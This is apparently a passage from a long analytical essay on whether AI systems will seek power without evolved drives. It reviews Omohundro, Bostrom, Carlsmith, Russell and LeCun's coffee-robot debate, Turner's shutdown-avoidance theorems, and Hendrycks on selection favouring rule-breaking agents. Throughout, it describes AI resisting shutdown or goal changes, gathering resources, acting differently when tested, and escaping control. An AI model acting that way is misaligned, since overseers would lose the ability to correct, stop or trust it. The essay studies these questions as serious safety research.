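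Drexler's conclusion is more modest than step 5. He denies only that survival drives emerge by default, and he lists several other ways a system could come to pursue its own goals. It might learn to do so through reinforcement learning in an interactive environment, or by imitating the people in its training text. Its designers might build it to maintain goals over time, or a company might set it to maximise profit. Drexler thinks developers can prevent these outcomes because they depend on particular choices. But if a system could acquire its own goals in these ways, premise 3 is false as stated, leaving only a claim about which outcomes are likely.

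Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is on his opponents, who must show that every sufficiently capable AI will be dangerous, while he needs only one workable design that isn't. He proposes a design that imitates a large organisation. Some models draft plans, others evaluate them, and people choose among the plans. Other models then carry out the chosen plan with limited authority and resources, while monitoring systems report the results. If this design works, it refutes the claim that capable AI must seek power. But companies might still build AI differently, and power-seeking is a reasonable worry even if only some widely used systems are prone to it.

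### Goals that end with the task

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI development to domestication, argues in an essay for Human Progress that a program can pursue a goal without resisting shutdown. A chess engine chooses the moves most likely to lead to victory, so in a loose sense it wants to win, and being unplugged would stop it from winning. Yet no chess engine resists being switched off, even one move from checkmate, because its goal covers only the game it is playing.

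Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concludes that people use the word "goal" for two different things. An evolved creature's goals are non-negotiable drives that persist across situations and come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to preserve it, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context. He thinks people who expect AI to dominate start with the second kind of goal and then reason as if it were the first.

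The chess engine shows that a system can be very good at reaching a goal without doing anything to protect its pursuit of that goal. But the engine represents only pieces and squares, and none of its moves could affect an off switch, so it would leave the switch alone whatever kind of goal it had. A fairer test would use an agent that can foresee its own shutdown and has tools that might prevent it.

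For more capable systems, Boudry recommends building the limits in. A system should pursue its target only while it is running and subject to further instructions, and any resistance to shutdown should set its reward to zero. The last rule works in some cases but not others. Suppose an agent that maximises its reward has earned 4 points and will have 10 if it finishes the job. Accepting shutdown leaves it with 4 and resisting leaves it with 0, so it accepts. But if there is a 50% chance that nobody will notice the resistance, resisting is worth 5 on average, so the agent resists. Even if resistance is always noticed, an agent that has earned nothing yet gets 0 either way, so the rule gives it no reason to cooperate.

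Developers also cannot write a goal into a neural network as they would a line of code. They reward behaviour, and the network learns some rule that produces it. Boudry accepts that developers may increasingly have to select for behaviour they like without fully understanding what causes it, and notes that dog breeders did the same for millennia. But a breeder who judges only by behaviour can't easily tell an animal that always obeys from one that obeys only when watched.

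### Selection for submissiveness

Heylighen agrees with Boudry and Drexler that selection acts on AI, and he is the most definite about its direction. People keep the technologies that are useful to them, and developers train language models on human ratings of their answers. In his view, this makes AI "the opposite of selfish, dominant, or competitive". He thinks it tends to make models submissive, even sycophantic, and that the real danger is that chatbots will reinforce people's delusions or self-destructive ideas. Drexler has a similar worry about systems that give people what they appear to want, as social media algorithms do when they maximise engagement.

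The sycophancy of chatbots is good evidence that training favours pleasing the user. But a submissive agent could still seek power on its user's behalf. If told to win a market or an election, it could gather a great deal of money, access and influence purely out of obedience, whereas a submissive animal is by definition not the dominant one.

### The worry without the analogy

The main objection to all these arguments is that their opponents never claimed AI would seek power out of primate-like instincts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this objection in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He is concerned with systems that plan in pursuit of objectives and understand the world well enough to see how power would help their plans succeed. Such a system would have a reason to gain power whether or not it resembled a primate, so showing that AI lacks a primate's instincts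 doesn't refute Carlsmith's argument.

This objection applies most strongly to Pinker. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", and readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that he had overlooked instrumental convergence. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with a scenario that illustrates their point. The scenario comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write, and describes an AI with no interest in rank that kills nearly everyone because people have become "too much of an impediment" to its expansion.

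Pinker addressed a version of this worry in 2018. He called the story of the paper-clip machine self-refuting, because the machine would have to be brilliant enough to transmute elements yet too stupid to understand what its makers meant. He argued that the ability to interpret people's intentions is part of intelligence. That may well be true, but his own distinction between thinking and wanting weakens the reply, because a machine could understand exactly what its makers meant and still lack the motivation to do it.

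Boudry also quotes Pinker's remark that we already know of a highly advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer: "They're called women." In a footnote, Boudry concedes that women still protect their own lives and won't let other people manipulate their goals. Instrumental convergence predicts both behaviours, and neither requires a wish to conquer.

Boudry and Drexler have a better answer than Pinker because they question whether AI systems will have the kind of goals that Carlsmith's argument depends on. Drexler accepts instrumental convergence, given its conditions. One condition, which he finds in Bostrom's statement of the thesis, is that the system pursues final goals rather than only reasoning about them when asked. For example, a model can write a takeover plan to answer an exam question without starting to carry it out.

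Boudry goes further and doubts that language models have interests at all. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings has no conscious intentions, but the spread of its genes depends on whether the deception works. Whether a deployed model deceives a user has no effect on its future copies, so he sees only the appearance of deception, as when a chatbot professes love. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has defended talk of drives and motivations in AI as "useful and predictive". That seems enough for Carlsmith's purposes. If people can predict an agent's actions by treating it as having a goal, they can also predict that it will take steps that serve the goal, whatever is happening inside it. Boudry regards the alarming behaviour of models in some tests as role-play, but he also says that such role-play is enough reason not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email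 and bank accounts.

Heylighen disputes a different step in the argument, denying that any agent could reason its way to power. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No machine can evaluate them all, so a useful one must consider only steps that look plausible. Language models learn what is plausible from human writing, which already reflects human values, so he argues that a model asked to maximise paper-clip production would never suggest using human flesh. Heylighen thus rejects the separation of intelligence from values, on which the first premise of Zador, LeCun and Pinker depends.

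The numbers are correct, but they don't show that power-seeking is impossible. Chess engines can't examine every sequence of moves either, yet they beat every human player, partly by using rough measures of a good position, such as having more pieces than the opponent. An agent could treat money and access as similar measures. Both help with obstacles the agent hasn't foreseen, so they are especially useful when it can't think everything through. Acquiring them is also a plausible step by human standards, unlike using human flesh. People often seek more money or authority before starting a difficult project, and often write about doing so.

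### Agents that run for longer

Boudry's remark that a language model will sit there until somebody asks it something describes a chatbot well, but an agent in the middle of a long project already has its instructions and keeps acting on them. One reader of his essay objected that agents already pursue goals over short periods, that these periods are lengthening fast, and that agents with fairly coherent goals over long periods will arrive soon. Longer tasks alone would not prove the reader right, since a model could complete a long task without having any goal beyond it.

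Boudry is right about such agents only if their goals lapse when the task ends or a person steps in, even after training that rewards them for finishing despite obstacles. His argument also assumes that limited goals give agents little reason to seek power, which is only partly true. The agent that reached for the master credentials only had to correct a manager's name. Longer tasks bring more chances of interruption and more occasions when extra access or money would help. A deadline limits how long power stays useful, so bounded goals should reduce power-seeking but won't necessarily eliminate it.

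Drexler answers that long tasks require continuity of knowledge, which does not require a continuous self. A series of short-lived models could finish a year-long project by passing on their notes. But the notes would have to include the objective, and each model that read them would have the same reason as the last to keep the project from being stopped. To guard against this, his design has people choose the plans and limits the authority of the models that carry them out. Both safeguards take time and money, and a company in a hurry could remove them without making its models less intelligent.

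## The case that the usefulness of power is enough

An agent that has to finish a project doesn't need a survival instinct to protect it. The agent only has to know that the project will fail if somebody stops it early. Defenders of instrumental convergence think the same reasoning applies to almost any objective.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the first well-known version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to get more computing power, which would improve its play, and to resist changes to its goal, which would make it play less. Unlike Boudry's chess engine, which represents only the board, the robot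 cares about future games and understands that it is a machine with an off switch. Omohundro predicted that a carelessly designed robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he applies them to anything trying to accomplish something, from companies to insect hives, and writes that they "are not restricted to systems that have evolved". He allows for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

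Natural selection has a smaller part in Omohundro's account, as one of the forces that make agents rational. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, and rivals could profit from these circular preferences. Selection and markets both remove such flaws, but only the ones that competitors are currently exploiting. Omohundro expects a self-modifying AI to look for all its flaws in advance, and so to come close to perfect economic rationality.

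The argument doesn't require an agent to be fully consistent. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit them. The chess robot has a reason to stay on as long as it can work out that being switched off would stop it playing chess.

### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this claim the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its usual wording. The thesis is that certain things raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* repeats the list.

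On Bostrom's account, an agent has a more basic reason to protect its goal than to protect itself, and the goal can outlast any individual. Software can copy itself or move to another machine, so an agent may have little reason to preserve any particular copy as long as something continues to pursue its goal. This weakens Drexler's point that an AI system may have no lasting individual for a survival drive to protect.

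Bostrom would expect an evolved intelligent alien to care about food, injury and offspring, and perhaps about its reputation, but he thinks an artificial mind might care about none of these. He also observes that people accumulate wealth far beyond their needs, largely to gain status, mates and influence. He argues that an AI without social rivals could still have reason to accumulate more than a modest amount, because resources have other uses, such as faster computing, spare copies and stronger defences.

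Even an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paper clips could use extra resources to count them again. Each recount is worth less than the last but never quite nothing, so the agent will keep counting if doing so has no downside and it has nothing better to do. In practice, getting resources usually takes effort. Bostrom accepts that agents without an easy way of getting them may not find them worth the trouble, and that the same may be true of agents with equally powerful competitors.

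### Buying a ticket without liking tickets

Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading. Most adults file tax returns because trouble with the tax office would interfere with other things they want, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point with an example from air travel in *Instrumental convergence*. Everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere and saw that a ticket would get them there. The fact that they all have tickets doesn't mean that they enjoy buying them, or that people need a special urge to buy tickets in order to end up on a plane.

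Wanting something as a means leads to different behaviour from wanting it for its own sake. Someone who loved plane tickets might buy several for the same flight, but someone who just wants to reach San Francisco buys one, and won't pay $20,000 for it if another seller charges $400. An agent that wants power only as a means should likewise give it up whenever that serves its goal better, much as a chess program sacrifices a pawn to reach checkmate. A separate drive for resources could even make an agent worse at its job, since a paper-clip maker that valued metal for its own sake might hoard it.

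Natural selection did give people separate drives for some useful things. Yudkowsky's example is curiosity, which leads people to value knowledge for itself and not only for its uses. Selection may likewise explain why an animal has power as a terminal goal.

The $400 ticket also shows a limit of the argument, because it can be better than no ticket without being the best choice. Similarly, showing that some form of power is better than doing nothing doesn't show that agents will seek it, since another plan may be better still. Yudkowsky thinks "acquire resources" is general enough to beat the alternatives for most goals, but a specific plan such as mining with pickaxes probably is not.

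### Which agents the argument covers

Carlsmith limits the argument to systems that meet three conditions. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. And they have strategic awareness, which means that this model is accurate enough to represent what would happen if they gained or lost power over people and their surroundings.

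Carlsmith lists capability because it makes power-seeking dangerous, and planning and awareness because they allow an agent to see that power is useful and act on that. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans but, like Boudry's chess engine, has no model of anything beyond the board. A language model doesn't count as a planner just because it writes a business plan on request. Carlsmith doesn't require an agent's objectives to be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances.

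Carlsmith hypothesizes that if a system meets these conditions and a flaw in its objectives leads it to make plans its designers did not intend, it will by default also seek power in ways they did not intend. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others is more likely to be able to achieve one it prefers when it has more options.

As a rudimentary example, he cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team earned reward for touching the blocks and ramps, but the hiders learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out, and later to take the ramps before the seekers could use them. The agents valued these objects, if at all, for what they could do with them. But the teams trained by competing with each other, so the experiment doesn't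 show that resource-seeking would appear without competition.

### Russell, LeCun and the coffee robot

Zador and LeCun's 2019 article set off an argument on Facebook, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied with the example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot will press the button, however small the chance of being switched off, even though it has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

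To put numbers on this, suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 and that the human switches the robot off 1% of the time. If the robot simply sets out, it can expect 0.99. If it presses the button first, it is certain to deliver the coffee and gets 1. LeCun answered that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a superintelligent machine without safeguard terms in its objective, which he compared to building cars without brakes. The table shows the effect of adding a penalty of 10, along with a plan in which the robot covers its off switch and harms nobody:

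| Plan | Reward for coffee only | Penalty for harming a human | Penalty for harming a human or covering the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Press the button, then fetch | 1 | −9 | −9 |
| Cover the switch, then fetch | 1 | 1 | −9 |

A penalty for harming people stops the robot from pressing the button, as LeCun expected, but its best plan is now to cover the switch. Zador had suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch and leave people alone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. The broader penalty solves the problem, but it is easy to get right here because there are only three plans to consider. The designers of a capable agent would have to foresee far more.

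Zador also objected that attacking people is risky. If they destroy the robot in 5% of the cases where it presses the button, pressing is worth only 0.95 and the robot should leave the human alone. Russell answered that this changes the problem, and compared it to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Zador preferred to compare the problem to finding two numbers that add up to 4, with the killer robot being like the answer 642 and −638, which is correct but not natural. Russell's example proves that a harmless goal can give a machine a reason to take power, but Zador is right that one example doesn't show how often this will happen.

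LeCun also argued that the robot loses its reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, but this assumes it will never have to fetch another cup. He added that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate each other. But an animal that seldom meets its rivals gains little from rank, so instrumental reasoning wouldn't lead it to seek dominance.

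Russell replied to the point about safeguards that designers give machines the wrong objective all the time, because the usual way of building AI assumes a fixed objective that the designers already know. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks, Russell took this as proof that the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought the episode was unremarkable, because nobody can predict every effect of an objective and people must therefore be able to update it. He argued that this is easier with machines than with people, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

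Updating worked at Facebook because the software couldn't foresee or prevent the change, but an agent with strategic awareness might be able to do both. If the coffee robot expects engineers to make it fetch tea instead, it has the same reason to stop them as to stop someone from switching it off. LeCun's remedy is therefore most dependable for systems that don't meet Carlsmith's conditions.

In this exchange, LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence but thought it mattered only in a "fantasy world" where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines give them "moronic objectives". That argument doesn't depend on the absence of natural selection. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also took part, concluded that the question was whether people can deal with mismatches between a machine's objective and their own values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be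 satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success but Russell might not.

In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student, complained that nobody had seen that they should be debating how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given the environment and one's beliefs about the agent's objective. Turner had set out to calculate this probability.

### Markov decision processes

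Turner's mathematics uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent makes one choice after another. The model has states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and actions. Each action moves the agent to a new state, sometimes by chance, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. Different reward functions represent different goals.

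Agents may care less about later rewards than about earlier ones. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, measures how much less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when one step away and 0.81 when two steps away. The value of a state under a given policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. An optimal policy is one that gets the highest possible value from every state.

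Discounting affects even the coffee robot's choice. If fetching the coffee takes one step and pressing the button first adds another, setting out at once is worth 0.99γ and pressing the button first is worth γ², where γ is the discount factor. Pressing is better only if γ is greater than 0.99. With a lower γ, the robot does better to accept the 1% risk and leave the human alone, so Russell's "however small" is correct only if pressing the button takes no time and has no other drawback for the robot.

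### Turner's definition of power

Turner and colleagues measure the power an agent has in a state by how well it could do from there, on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state and R is a reward function picked at random from a range of possible goals. V(s, γ) is the highest value the agent can get from s if R is its goal. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can't change it. E is the average over all the reward functions.

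The fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step. It divides the total by the sum of the weights on future rewards, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, which equals γ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, this sum is 9. Without this division, power would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

The result depends on which goals go into the average. If the only possible goal is to be shut down, an agent has the most power when it is already off. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that one state offers more power than another for most ranges of goals, not just for a range chosen to give that answer.

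### An agent that can shut down or stay on

In a simple example, an agent can either shut down for good or walk into a corridor with three doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. Shutdown and the three rooms each have a reward between 0 and 1, chosen independently, with every value equally likely. A high reward for shutdown means that being off serves the agent's goal well. The agent doesn't discount future rewards, so only where it ends up matters.

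After shutdown the agent has no choices left, so it gets whatever reward shutdown has, which is 0.5 on average. From the corridor it can pick the best of three rooms. The chance that all three rewards are below some number x is x³, so the best of them averages 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The agent's power is therefore 0.5 if it shuts down and 0.75 if it stays on.

We can also count how many goals favour each choice. The agent can end up shut down or in one of three rooms, and each of these four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is best for one reward function in four, so staying on is best for three in four. With nine rooms, staying on would be best for nine in ten.

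These agents avoid shutdown for the same reason they would avoid any one of the rooms if the choice were between that room and the other three places, not because they dislike shutdown in particular.

If the agent discounts, the reward in the corridor matters too. If this reward is random in the same way as the others, the share of reward functions for which staying on is better is 0.5 + γ/4, or 72.5% when γ is 0.9 and 62.5% when it is 0.5. An agent that cares only about the next step is as likely to prefer shutdown as the corridor, because it gives no weight to the three extra options that come later.

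### The symmetry theorem

The example assumed that rewards were random and independent. Turner and colleagues' main theorem drops this assumption by counting rearrangements of a single goal. For example, an agent whose goal assigns 0.9 to shutdown and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three rooms does best by shutting down. But those four numbers can be arranged in 24 ways, and only 6 give shutdown the highest. In the other 18, the agent does best by staying on. The split is the same for any four different numbers. When Turner and colleagues write that something is true for "most" reward functions, they mean that it is true for at least half of the rearrangements in a count like this one.

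The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that gets the highest possible average reward over an endless future. It compares the long-run patterns that such an agent can settle into, such as staying in one room or moving for ever between two. Call one set of these patterns A and another set B. There are two conditions:

1. A contains a copy of B. In other words, by swapping certain states in pairs, one can turn every pattern in B into a pattern in A.
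2. The patterns in A and B have no states in common with any other pattern that could be the single best one for some reward function.

In that case, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour A over B as favour B over A. The same is true for any probability distribution over reward functions. If A also includes a pattern outside the copy of B that is the single best one for some reward function, then more rearrangements favour A than favour B for at least some starting reward functions or distributions.

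In the example, B is shutdown and A is the three rooms. Swapping shutdown with the first room turns B into part of A, and the other two rooms are left over. The theorem is true because, whenever a reward function favours B, exchanging the rewards of the swapped states produces one that favours A. This exchange never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour A as favour B.

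Most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown if the agent could stay indefinitely in at least two other states. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. The game ends if a ghost catches the player, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score. By the same reasoning, a robot will tend not to stay for ever at any particular spot in a room. It may still pass through that spot, however, whereas it can't leave shutdown once it has entered.

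A separate result connects where the best policies lead with power. If an agent doesn't discount future rewards, a state that leads to more long-run patterns also gives it more power for most ranges of goals. Suppose the agent comes to a fork where each path leads to its own separate set of patterns, and one set contains a copy of the other. The path to the larger set will tend to be both the better choice and the one that gives more power.

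The action that leads to more power isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 0.75 and another to 0.67, yet the first is best for only one reward function in three. So their theorem isn't true merely because of how they define power. They also prove a version that covers every discount rate, but few environments are symmetrical enough for it to apply.

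### What the proofs establish without evolution

The proofs don't involve ancestors, reproduction or rivals. So if wanting power as a means to other goals counts as a motive for power, the proofs contradict the premise that such a motive arises only through a history of selection.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about goals. The paper considers agents that face a finite series of choices and chance events and may rank the final outcomes in any way. Suppose one option lets the agent do everything another would, and more. An agent with randomly chosen goals is then more likely to take the option that allows more. If that option improves the agent's chances whatever its goals, the agent is practically certain to take it and will even run a small risk to get it.

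Survival roughly fits this description. An agent that survives can do nothing, which leaves the world much as it would be without the agent, or it can act. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that the options then often can't be ranked by power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that random desires also favour other things, including choices that leave less to chance.

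None of this proves anything about dominance. Turner and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that patient agents will tend to gather resources in ways that leave others with less. They write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power from others. In the corridor example, the agent keeps its options open without anyone losing anything.

The proofs also assume an agent that already has a goal and is good at pursuing it. Turner and colleagues warn that the policies real systems learn are rarely optimal. Natural selection gave animals both their goals and the ability to pursue them, while an AI system has to get both from the way people develop it.

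## The case that AI development is itself a form of selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, agrees with LeCun and Pinker that natural selection tends to make animals selfish, but thinks it also acts on AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition between companies and between armies determines which AI systems people copy, that this process is natural selection, and that it will favour systems that deceive people and gain power. If he is right, AI systems could acquire something like an animal's drives without anyone intending it. The argument from evolution would then fail because its fourth premise, that AI has no history of selection, would be false.

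### How AI systems meet the conditions

Natural selection needs variation, differences in fitness, and heredity. Hendrycks replaces heredity with a looser condition he calls retention, which requires only that each version resemble the one before. A developer who trains a new model from scratch usually reuses the network design, data and training environments that worked last time, so the new model resembles the old one even if it keeps none of the old weights.

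AI systems also vary, because companies, armies and private users adapt them to different jobs. Their fitness is how widely they spread, including through imitation by competitors. Hendrycks illustrates this with web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and its successor, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's design therefore spread to a competitor's product, even though browsers don't reproduce.

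Hendrycks bases the three conditions on an equation that George Price published in 1970. If copies keep a trait unchanged, the equation gives the change in its average over one round of copying:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, and w is the number of copies it leaves. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

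Suppose that 10% of the AI agents on the market will break a rule when they can get away with it. Customers don't ask for rule-breaking, but these agents get slightly better results, so customers make 1.2 copies of them for every copy of a strict agent. The covariance between rule-breaking and number of copies is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and the average number of copies is 1.02, so the share of rule-breakers rises by about 1.8 percentage points in the first round. They make up about half the population after 12 rounds and more than 90% after 25.

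The result changes if testers remove enough of the rule-breakers. If they catch and delete a quarter of them in each round, each one leaves an average of 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 copies, and the trait dies out. If they catch a tenth, each leaves 1.08 copies, and the trait still spreads. The break-even point is one in six. Much of the disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics is about how much an undesirable trait helps a system spread and how reliably people can detect it.

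### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks expects the pressure to come from people handing over more and more work to AI. A company first checks everything its AI does. After months without a mistake, it drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and gives the system a bank account and authority over staff to achieve them. Companies that refuse fall behind. Less scrupulous ones change "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law", so their agents can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and more.

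Armies face a harsher version of the same choice. In one of Hendrycks's examples, commanders who believe they will certainly lose a war unless they give AI more autonomy might well do so, even though they see a 10% chance of losing control of it.

Some traits would spread under these conditions even if no system aimed at spreading. People will be less likely to switch off an AI system if it is so entangled in a company's daily work that removing it would be disruptive, so it is more likely than an easily removed system to still be around to be copied. An agent that gains influence and resources also tends to do more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep it.

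Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already works against safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to neural networks, which perform better but are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the systems themselves became more selfish.

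Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that displaces a worker by doing the job more cheaply is selfish by this definition. The power loom was too, but few people would say it had a drive for dominance. Hendrycks answers that AI agents, unlike looms, can act flexibly and on their own.

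Hendrycks also separates selfishness from power-seeking. An agent that hoards resources may leave fewer copies of itself than one that spends them on creating helpers, and elephants have evolved to be smaller and weaker in places without predators. He therefore expects the values of competing AI systems to converge on whatever helps them spread, which he calls fitness convergence. A machine that cared only about paper clips would do badly against rivals that spent nothing on them. On this account, AI systems will seek power where it helps them spread, much as female elephants compete more for rank where they cannot easily avoid each other.

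Natural selection has also produced cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group who failed to feed, and worker ants give up reproducing. Hendrycks argues that the usual causes of such behaviour will not protect people. Animals return favours when the other party has something to offer, and he thinks people will have little to offer much more capable machines. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems have far more in common with one another than with people. The argument about favours depends on how capable machines are compared with people. For now, people supply AI systems with chips and electricity and decide which ones to copy, so a system gains a lot by serving them well.

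### Typical and marginal cases of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think very little follows from this. They draw on *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a 2009 book in which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that evolving populations can be more or less Darwinian. He placed populations on several scales, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves, how much their success depends on their own features rather than luck, and how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning how closely similar individuals match in success.

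Typical cases score high on most of these scales. Marginal ones miss something. Most computer viruses copy themselves but never mutate, so they have no source of new variation. Empires grow at different rates depending on their strengths, but they have no clear moments of reproduction. Boudry and Friederich place AI development a long way from the typical cases:

| | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI development |
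|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Largely engineers' ideas, perhaps some trial and error |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Who selects | Nobody | People with some foresight |

The row on inheritance matters because companies quickly borrow each other's improvements. Selection builds complex adaptations by adding small changes within a lineage, which works less well when lineages keep merging. Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on the row on who selects. Lewontin's conditions are met whether a famine or a farmer determines which animals breed, but famines and farmers can favour opposite traits. They accuse Hendrycks of using the broad definition to prove that natural selection acts on AI, and then predicting its results as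 if the selection were blind.

Hendrycks deliberately drops the distinction between natural and artificial selection. He argues that competing companies can't select whatever they like, because they have to choose the systems that keep them in business. In his view, nearly all commercial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. This describes the pressure on companies reasonably well, but it leaves open which traits the pressure favours. Competition among dairy farmers, for example, has led them to breed cows that give more milk, but not cows that are harder to handle.

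### What breeding for tameness does

An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich conclude that today's AI systems are fully domesticated. People decided what to build and release, rather than GPT-4 producing GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

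Dogs show how much selection can matter. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and when a dog attacks people, they often kill it or prevent it from breeding. The resulting animals are far from domineering towards their owners.

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known experiment on tameness. He bred silver foxes from fur farms, selecting the ones that were calmest around people. Within a few generations, some pups wagged their tails at people and sought their company. Researchers later bred another line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became fiercer. Some of the tame foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, and the experiment became famous as a rapid repeat of the domestication of dogs.

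Kathryn Lord and other biologists challenged that account in 2019. The foxes descended from stock that Canadian fur farmers had been breeding since the 19th century, so Belyaev didn't start with wild animals, and some of the unusual physical traits had appeared before the experiment. This undermines the claim that selecting for tameness brings a whole set of bodily changes with it. It weakens much less the finding that matters here, that selection can make animals either tamer or more aggressive towards people.

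The foxes, however, did not know what the researchers were testing. An animal that was calm when a person approached its cage was probably calm in general, so the test measured roughly what Belyaev wanted. If an AI system can recognise a test, testers can't rely on its behaviour in the test to show how it behaves elsewhere.

Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People bred some dogs to fight, and breeds such as the American Bully XL can be dangerous even to their owners. An army could likewise control every copy of an AI system and select the copies that are best at killing or at taking over enemy networks. Such a system would be fully domesticated and still seek power in the full sense.

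### What happens when animals go feral

A domesticated population goes feral when people stop controlling its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous with AI. If systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money, blind selection would favour those best at surviving and hardest to switch off.

Evidence from animals and plants suggests that the effects of domestication would neither vanish at once nor last reliably. Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on feral populations in *Getting Back to Nature* and concluded that going feral does not simply reverse domestication. Feral roosters are more aggressive towards other chickens and more alert to predators than domestic roosters are. But in many species whose brains shrank under domestication, feral populations have mostly kept the smaller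 brains. Dingoes are an exception, perhaps because they have been feral for thousands of years.

A lost trait can return without the original change being reversed. Farmers bred rice to keep its seeds until harvest, but weedy rice in the United States has regained the ability to scatter them. The genetic changes responsible are not at the main site that domestication altered. So even if developers found and protected the part of a network that made a model obedient, selection might bring back disobedience through another part.

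These comparisons have weaknesses. Gering and colleagues point out that many studies compare feral animals with domestic relatives from outside the population they came from, and that nobody has systematically worked out how much of the change in behaviour is learned. Animals also breed slowly. If AI generations pass far faster, as Hendrycks expects, any leftover tameness might not last long.

### Markets as breeders

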